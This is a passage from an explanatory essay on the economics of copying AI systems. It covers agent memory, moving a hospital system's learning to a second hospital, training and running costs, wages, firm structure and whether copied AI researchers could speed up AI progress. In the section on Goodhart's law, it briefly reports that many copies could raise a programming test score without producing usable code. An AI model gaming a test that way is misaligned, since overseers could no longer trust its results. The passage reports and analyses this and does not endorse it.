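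Newer models make better use of notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes work on what an agent should write down and how it can correct its notes later. On the database test, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary. If the maximum score is 1, that is 53% of the possible gain. The best result that Asawa and colleagues highlighted on this test was 43.6%, though Anthropic used different software around the model.

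Anthropic also had models play the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. 机器之心 reports that after about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had written nine files and a short overview, and had won four badges. The older model recorded every battle and item, so its notes kept going out of date and took longer and longer to read. Fable 5 mostly wrote down plans and rules it had tested, which it couldn't read off the screen. Opus 5.5 took a similar approach and finished the game.

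ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test of learning unfamiliar environments, using software that let it carry forward notes of its choice. So the newest models can learn a good deal during a task while their weights stay the same.

Continual-ARC tests whether that learning is still useful later by bringing puzzles back, with new inputs, after a gap. Each wrong answer or extra demonstration uses up part of a budget. Agents running on GPT-6 Luna saved almost none of it with the notes they chose to keep, according to *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026). In one case the notes contained only general advice. When the researchers told the agents to keep one working program per puzzle, they saved 17% to 62% of the budget that learning could save.

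Those programs help with puzzles the agent has seen before, but Lorica reports that changing the weights helped with new ones. A model with 9 billion weights was trained with guidance from a stronger model while two users shared it, and it went from solving about 18% of unseen puzzles to 62%. Some of the gain came from learning to use the surrounding software. This supports Patel's claim that weights can hold skills that are hard to pass on in notes, at least for small puzzles.

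None of these tests lasts as long as a job. Many other evaluations reset everything between tasks, which never happens in a workplace. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes a study by Romain Froger and colleagues in which agents were less reliable in sessions without resets, but training them on sequences of tasks helped.

### Learning once per place

What a copy learns on the job is also digital, so a new instance can start with the old one's notes and weight changes. A person who replaces an experienced employee, by contrast, may need another six months to learn the job. For AI copies, local learning has to happen only once per place. If a company runs 500 instances in each of 100 hospitals, that means 100 rounds of local learning instead of 50,000, though the company still has to keep the knowledge current.

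Developers can train a model to use notes effectively before deployment, even when they can't supply the notes in advance. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), the startup Engram gave models a fixed set of good notes and trained them with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the gains persisted when the notes changed. A developer could train this skill once, include it in every copy, and leave each workplace to supply the notes.

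Instances that share notes can still interfere with each other's work. In one of Anthropic's tests, several agents wrote to the same table of contract terms at once and overwrote each other's entries, so the report contained only 41 of 57 required facts. When the agents used a separate page for each contract and exact quotations, the report contained all 57.

Running more copies also doesn't make real-world events happen faster, so a hospital still goes through only one winter a year, however many instances it runs. Patel notes that developers can have a thousand agents attempt the same programming task in parallel, but nobody can replay an election or a court case that way.

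### A year in one hospital

Suppose a system has spent a year in one hospital drafting discharge letters, following up on missing test results and warning doctors about possible pneumonia. The company that runs it wants to copy it to a second hospital.

| What it learned | At the second hospital |
|---|---|
| How to spot a discharge letter that omits a changed medication | Transfers |
| Workarounds for faults in the records software | Transfer if the second hospital uses the same version |
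| Who to call about a late blood test | Misleads |
| How likely a given warning sign is to mean pneumonia | Misleads if the patients differ |
| Individual patients' histories | Privacy law restricts moving them |
| The first hospital's prices and confidential procedures | The contract may forbid moving them |

A wrong estimate of risk is harder to notice than a wrong phone number, which will be discovered at the first call. Suppose a warning sign appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If a third of the X-ray patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, about 82% of the patients with the sign will have it. If only 1% of those at the second hospital have pneumonia, about 8% of the patients with the sign will have it.

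John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used X-rays from three hospitals. About a third of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other two. A network trained at two of the hospitals ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time on new images from those hospitals, but only 82% of the time at the third. Networks could also tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, so they could use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis.

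Outdated knowledge can be worse than none. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while one with no memory scored 0.31. When a copy moves to another hospital, many facts change at once. Copied knowledge is useful only while it fits the copier's surroundings, as in Rogers's model.

The company could mark every transferred note as unconfirmed and let the system check it before relying on it. That is easier if the note includes how the system learned it, which Opus 5 often records. Reviewing old records can also catch some errors. In one Pokémon run, Claude had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain, and it kept falling back to an earlier part of the route. Anthropic then had it compare its notes with the record of the game, a process Anthropic calls dreaming. Claude corrected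 the mistake and got through with the new note. But the first hospital's records can't show whether a note is true at the second, so the system would have to check the second hospital's records and ask its staff.

Privacy law restricts which records the company may use. In the United States, a hospital can share patient records with a company that works for it, but the company may generally use them only as its contract and the privacy rules allow. Those rules no longer cover properly de-identified records. Staff can delete patient information from written notes and keep the procedures, though a rare case may be recognizable without a name.

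They can't go through weights in the same way. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and other text word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. If the first hospital's system learned by training on patient records, its weights might contain similar details, and nobody could be sure of finding them all. The company would have to train the transferable part separately from the start, using only data it has permission to reuse. That data may exclude many of the cases from which the system learned its tacit skills, so the second hospital's copy might have to learn those skills again from its own patients.

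## The economics of training once and running many copies

A company that copies its system to a second hospital may have to pay for some local learning again, but not for the original training. Training is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many copies the company runs. The chips and electricity for one more copy are a marginal cost. If developing a model costs *F* and running one copy for a year costs *m*, a company that runs *n* copies for a year has to earn *F*/*n* + *m* per copy to break even.

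In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer described knowledge as non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use a design at once without using it up. A machine is rival, because two people can't run different jobs on it at full speed at the same time. A model's weights are non-rival, but the chips that run them are rival. Romer also pointed out that if competition pushes a product's price down to its marginal cost, sales pay for the machines and leave nothing for the design. Nobody then has a commercial reason to pay for the design unless someone can charge more than marginal cost for a while.

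### What one copy costs

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs for the models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. The $5 billion is the better figure for *F* because the final runs depended on the experiments. It leaves out salaries, however.

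At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5 in October 2025, an instance that writes 50 tokens a second costs $1.80 an hour, or about $16,000 for a year without a break. This estimate of *m* is rough because the price includes the seller's profit but not the charge for text the model reads.

| Copies running for a year | Development cost per copy | Running cost per copy | Total per copy |
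|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 billion | $16,000 | $5 billion |
| 1,000 | $5 million | $16,000 | $5.02 million |
| 100,000 | $50,000 | $16,000 | $66,000 |
| 1 million | $5,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 |
| 10 million | $500 | $16,000 | $16,500 |

An employer who spent $5 billion training one person would have to recover $125 million a year over a 40-year career. If the same money trained an AI model that ran as a million copies, each copy would have to recover only $5,000 in total. A person also couldn't get through the training text. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and at that rate 20 trillion tokens would take more than 300,000 years of work.

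Running many copies also justifies spending more on training to make each copy cheaper to run. If an extra $100 million of training cuts the running cost by 10%, it pays for itself once about 63,000 copies have run for a year.

Spreading the cost of training over many copies helps less when a model needs a lot of computation for every answer. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning, which the customer pays for each time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that the cost of any given ability soon drops. If a job costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it, and costs fall tenfold a year, the same job will cost $500 two years later.

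Spending on both training and running AI models has grown since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

Once training ends, the chips that did it are free to run copies. A standard rule of thumb gives a first estimate of how many. To process one token, a network does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training on that token takes about six, because working backward through the network to find the slopes takes about twice as much computation as the forward calculation. For a model with *N* weights and *D* training tokens,

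training compute = 6*ND*, and inference compute = 2*N* per token.

The same cluster can therefore process 6*ND*/2*N* = 3*D* tokens in the time it took to train the model. Model size cancels out because a larger model needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run. In a mixture-of-experts model, *N* counts only the weights that each token uses.

With 20 trillion training tokens, 3*D* is 60 trillion. A 100-day training run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster can process about 7 million tokens a second. It can therefore run about 140,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each.

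This calculation leaves out memory. If the model uses 100 billion weights per token, training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Denain and Wu assume chips that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and use 15% to 35% of that capacity for useful training work. At 35%, about 4,000 chips could finish in 100 days, and each would then have to serve 35 instances to reach 140,000 copies. If every instance had a conversation of 100,000 tokens with the 32-gigabyte cache mentioned earlier, those 35 would need more than a terabyte of memory. A chip holds about 100 gigabytes, so the true number of copies would be less than a tenth of 140,000. Many newer models store much less per token, so the shortfall would be smaller for them.

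Chips also tend to work less efficiently when they generate text because they have to reread the weights from memory at each step. Epoch AI assumes that only 5% to 30% of their capacity does useful work. Growth in raw computing power can also understate growth in the capacity to run AI. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when its raw computing power grew only 2.6 times.

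A developer can also run copies on chips outside the cluster it used for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. But some of that capacity has to go to training the next model.

### Published estimates

In an October 2025 article, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers on the tasks that AI could already do. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by 240,000, the number of tokens in a person's working day, gives about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour. By that measure, the same output equals the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. The 7 million estimate combines the two methods and has a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

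A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the world's new chips could run. They started from the high-bandwidth memory due to ship from 2025 through 2027, because its supply limits how many AI chips can be made. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models. An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time job takes about 40, so these agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

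AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI progress, emphasizes speed more. It predicts that one leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027.

| Estimate | Hardware | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | One training cluster | 140,000 instances, ignoring memory |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million human-equivalent workers |
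| Li and Bye | New AI chips worldwide, 2025–2027 | 33–171 million frontier agents, or 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's computing power | 1 million at 50 times human speed |

These estimates count different things on different hardware, so they contradict each other less than they appear to. None of them shows how many employees the copies could replace. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none of the models met its standard for an employee.

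### Why doubling the chips can more than double output

In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published a model of how training once and running many copies could affect economic growth. With twice as many chips, an owner can run twice as many copies, which doubles output. The owner can also use the chips to train a better AI system, so that each copy gets more done. New ideas can make human workers more productive too, but an economy cannot copy its workers.

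Let *T* be training compute and *I* inference compute. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions about output *f*:

- Twice as much inference compute gives twice the output, so *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) · *I* for some function *g*.
- An owner can trade one kind of compute for the other. With *x* times less training compute, *x*^*c* times more inference compute gives the same output: *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* · *x*^*c*).

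Developers routinely trade training compute against inference compute. Letting a model reason for longer, or make several attempts and keep the best one, can make up for less training. Distilling a large model into a small one uses more compute in training but less at inference.

Setting *x* = *T* in the second assumption gives *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(1, *I* · *T*^*c*). By the first assumption, that is proportional to *I* · *T*^*c*. Doubling both kinds of compute then gives

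(2*I*) · (2*T*)^*c* = 2^(1+*c*) · *I* · *T*^*c*.

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, though the estimate is very uncertain. Doubling the chips multiplies output by 4 if *c* is 1, and by about 2.8 if it is 0.5.

Erdil and Besiroglu then imagine an economy in which AI systems make chips and do nothing else. A share *q* of the chip stock *K* trains models, the rest runs them, and all output goes into new chips:

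d*K*/d*t* = (1 − *q*) · *K* · *T*^*c*, and d*T*/d*t* = *q* · *K*.

Their example sets *c* = 1, *q* = ½, and both *K* and *T* to 1 at the start, when the stock is growing at a rate of 50% per unit of time. Solving these equations gives the following times:

| Chip stock | Time reached | Time for this doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 0.43 |
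| 16 | 2.43 | 0.30 |

The stock would become infinite at time 3.14, so the model must stop applying before then. Erdil and Besiroglu write that whenever *K* doubles, *T* doubles too and growth speeds up by a factor of 2^*c*, which would be 2 here. Their equations give a smaller effect because *T*, all the training compute used so far, lags behind the number of chips. Growth speeds up by a factor of 1.7 with the first doubling and about 1.4 with later ones, and it still accelerates without limit.

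Actual chip sales have not accelerated like this. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total stock of AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. This doesn't refute the model, because people still do most of the work of making chips.

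### How far the assumptions hold

The fourfold gain counts units of output at fixed prices. If quadrupling the output halves its price, doubling the chips only doubles revenue, so there are no increasing returns in dollars. If the price falls by three-quarters, revenue doesn't rise at all. Li and Bye's figures suggest that falling prices could matter soon. If AI companies used 20% of the new computing power to serve customers at current prices, they would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Their revenue will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it keeps growing fivefold a year. But Epoch AI has also described a coming computing shortage that would raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller ones.

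Another weak point is that training and inference can in practice be traded for each other over only a few orders of magnitude. No amount of extra running time would let a barely trained model design a chip. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the trades can stay small. Suppose *c* = 1 and an owner starts with 100 units of each kind of compute. Doubling inference to 200 doubles the output. The owner can then switch to 200 units of training and 100 of inference without changing the output, and doubling inference again raises output to four times its original level. The ratio of training to inference stays between ½ and 2 throughout. They concede that the process must end somewhere, because generating a token takes at least about one operation.

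Training compute also gets harder to increase. Developers have multiplied the length of their largest training runs by about 1.4 each year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. Developers will probably reach that limit around 2027. After that, they will need more chips to increase training compute. Spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that building chips even faster would require dramatic economic changes.

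Chips in the model never wear out or become obsolete. In reality, a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, according to Venkat Somala of Epoch AI, so the price of a given amount of performance falls by a third each year. But old chips still compute, and even if a third of the chips failed in each unit of time, growth in the example would start at about 17% and still accelerate.

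The treatment of training is harder to defend because *T* only rises, as if each new model inherited the full benefit of all earlier training. New models do inherit some of that benefit, but OpenAI's Dota 2 project suggests that a developer may do better to train a new one from scratch.

It is reasonable to assume that twice as many copies produce twice as much when they do separate jobs, such as answering customers' questions, but not when they work on one project with steps that must happen in order. If a tenth of the work cannot be divided, even a million copies can finish at most ten times as fast as one. Epoch AI has raised the same problem for automated AI research.

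### How quickly a trained model loses its value

A developer has to recover its training costs before someone offers the same ability for less. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of math, science and games has fallen about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026). For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a hard science exam for about $0.30 a question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026).

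Suppose a model earns $100 million in its first quarter, its use stays the same, and its owner has to cut the price by 47% every quarter. It earns $53 million in the second quarter, $28 million in the third, $15 million in the fourth, and $17 million in all later quarters combined. The model therefore makes 92% of its lifetime earnings in its first year, whereas a person can use an education for 40 years.

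That example probably overstates how fast models lose value, because customers buy more when prices fall and the tests may overstate newer models' abilities. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be brittle elsewhere. On one hard set of math problems, it found that the cost of reaching the same score fell only about threefold in eight months.

Zhu (2026) measured the market differently in *The Price of Intelligence*, using 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell only about 10% a year, while the price adjusted for quality fell about 52%. At 52% a year, a model in steady use would earn about half its lifetime revenue in the first year instead of 92%. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. The quality adjustment is fragile, however, because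 leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly figure a great deal, even though it hardly changed the ranking of models.

Repeating old training also gets easier. By December 2025, a single Microsoft data center could perform, 23 times a month, as much computation as it took to train GPT-4, according to Lee (2025), *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

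### Rivals that distill a model or download its weights

A rival can avoid repeating the developer's experiments by learning what worked from publications and rumors, or by training on the model's answers. Anthropic has said that the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to distill it. If each exchange contained 4,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, the exchanges would have cost about $520,000. MiniMax spent about $141 million on computing for research over a year, and OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024. MiniMax still had to train on the answers, but collecting them was probably a small part of its costs.

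A company that copies successful methods should need fewer experiments, and so spend a larger share of its research computing on final training runs. Denain and Wu put that share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. But MiniMax's share drops to 12.2% without its video models, so the figures are weak evidence of how much experimentation rivals avoid by copying.

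When a developer releases a model with open weights, any company with suitable chips can run it without paying for its training. Competition among those companies should push the price toward the running cost, which leaves little to cover the cost of training. This is the difficulty Romer described. The developer may still earn money in other ways, but not from a monopoly on the weights.

Tabarrok thinks open models threaten the leading companies less than people assume, because those companies also keep making each level of performance cheaper to run. For example, OpenAI replaced o3 with a far cheaper model of its own. This may help OpenAI keep customers, but it doesn't help the company recover what it spent on o3.

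The lead gained by spending more on training may shrink in the long run. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, compares a model whose training budget stays at $1,000 with one whose budget grows 3.6 times a year. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's 2026 brief on their work, the gap in prediction error widens at first and then shrinks, as better chips and algorithms help both models and the larger budget brings diminishing returns. The researchers allow that small differences could still matter in direct competition, and that new kinds of training might change the result.

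### Wages when workers can be copied

Hanson argues in his essay on uploads that copying would push wages down until they barely cover the cost of the hardware, because making another upload is profitable as long as it earns more than it costs to run. This would happen even if most uploads refused to be copied, since copies of a few willing ones could fill all the jobs.

If people charge $100 an hour for a legal task that an AI copy can do just as well for $1.80, suppliers will add copies and undercut each other until the fee is close to $1.80. A human lawyer who does the same work will have to accept about the same fee. The cost of training doesn't keep the fee higher, because once a developer has paid it, any fee above the running cost is better than leaving the chips idle.

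But if there are only enough chips for 10,000 copies, and the last client they can serve would pay $40, the fee stays near $40. While the shortage lasts, human lawyers can still earn that much, and the owner of the chips keeps most of the difference between $40 and the cost of running them.

In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs consider a world in which AI surpasses people in most intellectual work and is easy to spread. They agree that people who do some kinds of work could then struggle to earn a wage, as scarce talent turns into something with a high fixed cost and almost no marginal cost. But people who know things the AI cannot access, such as how a particular firm works, might become more valuable. They add that wages could rise if AI generated more business ideas than the available people and other resources could carry out. Aaron Chatterji was OpenAI's chief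 economist when the paper came out, though the company had no part in it.

The effect also depends on whether the copies can work on their own. Chatterji and colleagues describe a model by Ide and Talamàs in which AI that works on its own raises total output more than AI that can only assist. But it mostly benefits the people who know the most, while AI that can only assist helps less knowledgeable workers.

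### Copied teams and copied firms

Patel argues that it may be worth copying whole teams, not just individuals. Copies of a small group that has worked well together, such as the people who built PayPal, could take on a thousand projects at once, with every member's skills intact. Because a company would spread the cost of training over so many copies, it could give each one the equivalent of doctorates in every relevant field.

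He expects management to change even more. Google's chief executive cannot oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and handle every negotiation. According to the economic research that Chatterji and colleagues draw on, firms have hierarchies because experts' time is scarce, so easy problems stay at the bottom and only the hard ones reach the top. A firm that could copy its experts would largely lose this reason for having a hierarchy.

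Patel exaggerates how little this would cost when he writes that "the marginal copy costs pennies". At $1.80 an hour, pennies pay for about a minute's work. He does expect computing to be the scarce resource, since he imagines Google spending $100 billion a year to run the central AI that makes its biggest decisions. A thousand copies of the PayPal team also couldn't all repeat PayPal's success, because part of it came from an opening in the market that the first copy would fill.

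He also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every industry. Branwen's answer is that companies are made of people, and nobody can copy people. An automated firm could copy its staff, procedures and culture, so a successful one could spread as a successful organism does. Patel asks why such a firm would ever pay another company's markup when it could make its own copies of the workers it needed. He thinks that firms will probably become much larger, but that one firm might not absorb the whole economy, because it would still need market profits and losses to tell when its internal plans had gone wrong.

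Chatterji and colleagues are less sure than Patel that copying would favor one giant firm. Large companies may have better access to chips, but startups have no old procedures to change. A single founder with many AI workers could build almost anything, but so could every competitor. AI might also work out rivals' trade secrets, which would make it hard for anyone to profit from a new idea for long. If a few companies controlled the AI that other firms needed, they could charge more for it and reduce those firms' profits.

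Patel expects a firm's value to lie mainly in knowledge that others can't copy, such as Tesla's driving data. He also expects the long-standing gap in knowledge between managers and shareholders to widen, because copies of the chief executive would know everything that happens inside the company, while shareholders would know no more than they do today.

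## Whether copying speeds up the growth of AI capability

Copying might speed up AI progress in three ways. First, a new model can start from what the last one learned. Second, a company can run many copies of a capable AI researcher, and will probably put many of them to work on the next model. Third, a single model can learn from the experience of all its deployed copies.

Progress accelerates only if each gain makes the next one come sooner. A lab that halves the time between its models and then keeps to the new schedule has sped up once, but its progress is not accelerating.

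### Starting where the last model stopped

As human knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to study before it can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the "burden of knowledge" in a 2009 paper. He found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age, specializing more, and working in teams more often. A model that inherits its predecessor's weights or skills can skip much of that study.

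Suppose a new model needs four months to relearn what the old one knew and two months to learn something new. Inheriting the old model's knowledge cuts the cycle from six months to two, so the rate of progress triples and then stays constant. If relearning would have taken eight months in the next generation and sixteen in the one after, inheritance saves more time with each generation. But it only keeps progress from slowing down, because the new learning still takes two months each time.

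The real saving is probably smaller, since large developers seem to pretrain from scratch when the design changes. Much of what they carry forward also isn't in the weights. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Anyone can download a public dataset, so this kind of progress passes between generations without copying weights. Some of it may still be inherited from older models, which developers use to filter and write training data. Patel and Han's training runs were at most about a millionth of the size of the run in the earlier worked example.

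### A workforce of copied researchers

The second route could have a much larger effect. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading lab will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of them AI systems. A lab cannot hire that many human researchers because too few people have the training.

To estimate what the extra researchers would add, economists often use a model of how research produces ideas that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let *A* be software efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computation. Let *L* be the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant,

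growth rate of *A* = *L*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*).

The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers add. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. But AI researchers run on software too. If a gain in *A* also makes them cheaper to run, the same chips can run twice as many when *A* doubles. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Growth accelerates only when *λ* is greater than *β*. Here is the effect of a tenfold gain in *A* when *λ* is 0.6:

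| | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ten times as many researchers | × 4.0 | × 4.0 |
| Effect of harder ideas | ÷ 3.2 | ÷ 6.3 |
| Resulting growth rate | 26% higher | 37% lower |

Copying can speed up progress a great deal even in the second column if the supply of chips keeps growing. Suppose it doubles every year and *β* is 0.8. If *L* grows only as fast as the chips, *A* settles into growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. If *L* grows with both the chips and *A*, *A* settles into growing by a factor of 8 a year, which is far faster but still a constant rate. These figures assume that only the number of researchers limits the research.

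### Copies that have the same idea

One reason for *λ* to be below 1 is that researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose there are ten equally promising ideas and each of ten researchers picks one at random. On average, they will try 6.5 different ideas. Identical copies could do worse because they have the same tastes. If each of ten copies has a 50% chance of picking the same favorite and otherwise chooses at random among the other nine, they will try an average of 4.9.

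A lab can reduce this waste more easily with copies than with people. It can give each copy a different idea, vary their instructions, and let them all read the same record of failed experiments. With perfect coordination, the ten copies would try all ten ideas. But if the same model also generated the list, coordination won't add ideas that the model would never generate.

A lab can also run its researchers faster instead of running more of them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. With *λ* at 0.6, ten copies do about four times as much as one. A single researcher who reads, thinks and types ten times as fast avoids duplicated work and might do close to ten times as much, until the work has to wait for something slower.

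More copies also can't make up for a missing ability. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can't reach the high apples, and a second robot of the same height would only help pick the low ones sooner. For some kinds of improvement, the possible gain is also small. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed, however many agents work on it.

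### Chips for experiments

Researchers need computing to test their ideas, and most of the computing that labs use for research already goes to experiments and other work besides the final training runs. If progress depends equally on labor and on computing for experiments, ten times as much labor with the same computing speeds it up by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, extra researchers don't speed up progress once all the chips are in use.

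Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labor can replace computing. One version of their analysis suggested that labor replaces computing easily, but the other, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, suggested that it hardly does.

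In his interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever made the optimistic case that research needs some computing but not the largest amount ever. He pointed out that AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom, used two graphics chips, and that the paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how a lab with 50 ideas could tell which was the next transformer without that kind of computing. Sutskever said his company had enough computing to convince itself and others, but he has a reason to believe this, since the company has much less money than its rivals.

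Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so an automated lab could run more experiments on the same chips. This helps less if the important discoveries work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency has improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and 1.5 for small ones. In their extreme example, capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by either *A* or *T*, whichever is smaller. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 does not increase capability until the lab gets more chips.

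Ho and Whitfill asked how much AI progress would accelerate with a million AI researchers, each better than the best human, and concluded that the existing data were too weak to settle the question. They want experiments. For example, a lab could randomly assign different amounts of labor and computing to similar research teams and compare what they achieve. This would be expensive, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by replacing human labor with AI labor.

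### Practice outside the data center

Even with plenty of chips, automated researchers may lack a way to tell whether a new model has become better at most kinds of work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems get good at what they can practice, and that for most jobs the practice material doesn't exist. The internet contains vast amounts of code, but its material on negotiating or running a company is mostly commentary, with no record of each step and its result. Reed argues that simulations wouldn't supply this material because they can't contain preferences that customers reveal only when offered a product.

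The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reed notes that on one programming test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A million copies working toward such a test could raise the score without producing more usable code.

AI research suffers less from this problem, because much of it is code with measurable results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. But they add that a narrow system might discover a much better way for models to learn on the job, which would quickly make the system broad. Reed answers that a lab would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method was better.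 This seems too strong, because a lab could test a learning method on thousands of unfamiliar games, programs and datasets. It would still need real workplaces to find out how far the results carried over.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to sustain acceleration without more chips or people. Software efficiency and research resources have each grown about threefold a year, which implies *λ*/*β* is around 1. Growth would then accelerate if doubling *A* more than doubled total research effort.

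They tested this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Doubling *A* adds about 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only 9% per point.

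However, the return appears to be rising. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now informally put the gain at about 12 times. By the same arithmetic, going from 4 to 12 would pass the threshold if it took fewer than about seven points. These estimates are people's impressions of their own work, which is only part of what goes into research. In a 2026 note for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

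The same paper roughly compares the benefit of better models with that of more copies. Raising a model's score on the index by one point helps about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies, so one copy of a model that scores ten points higher would do the work of 4 to 20 copies of the old one. The underlying estimates date from 2023 and are based on other tasks, so current models may differ.

### Two forecasts

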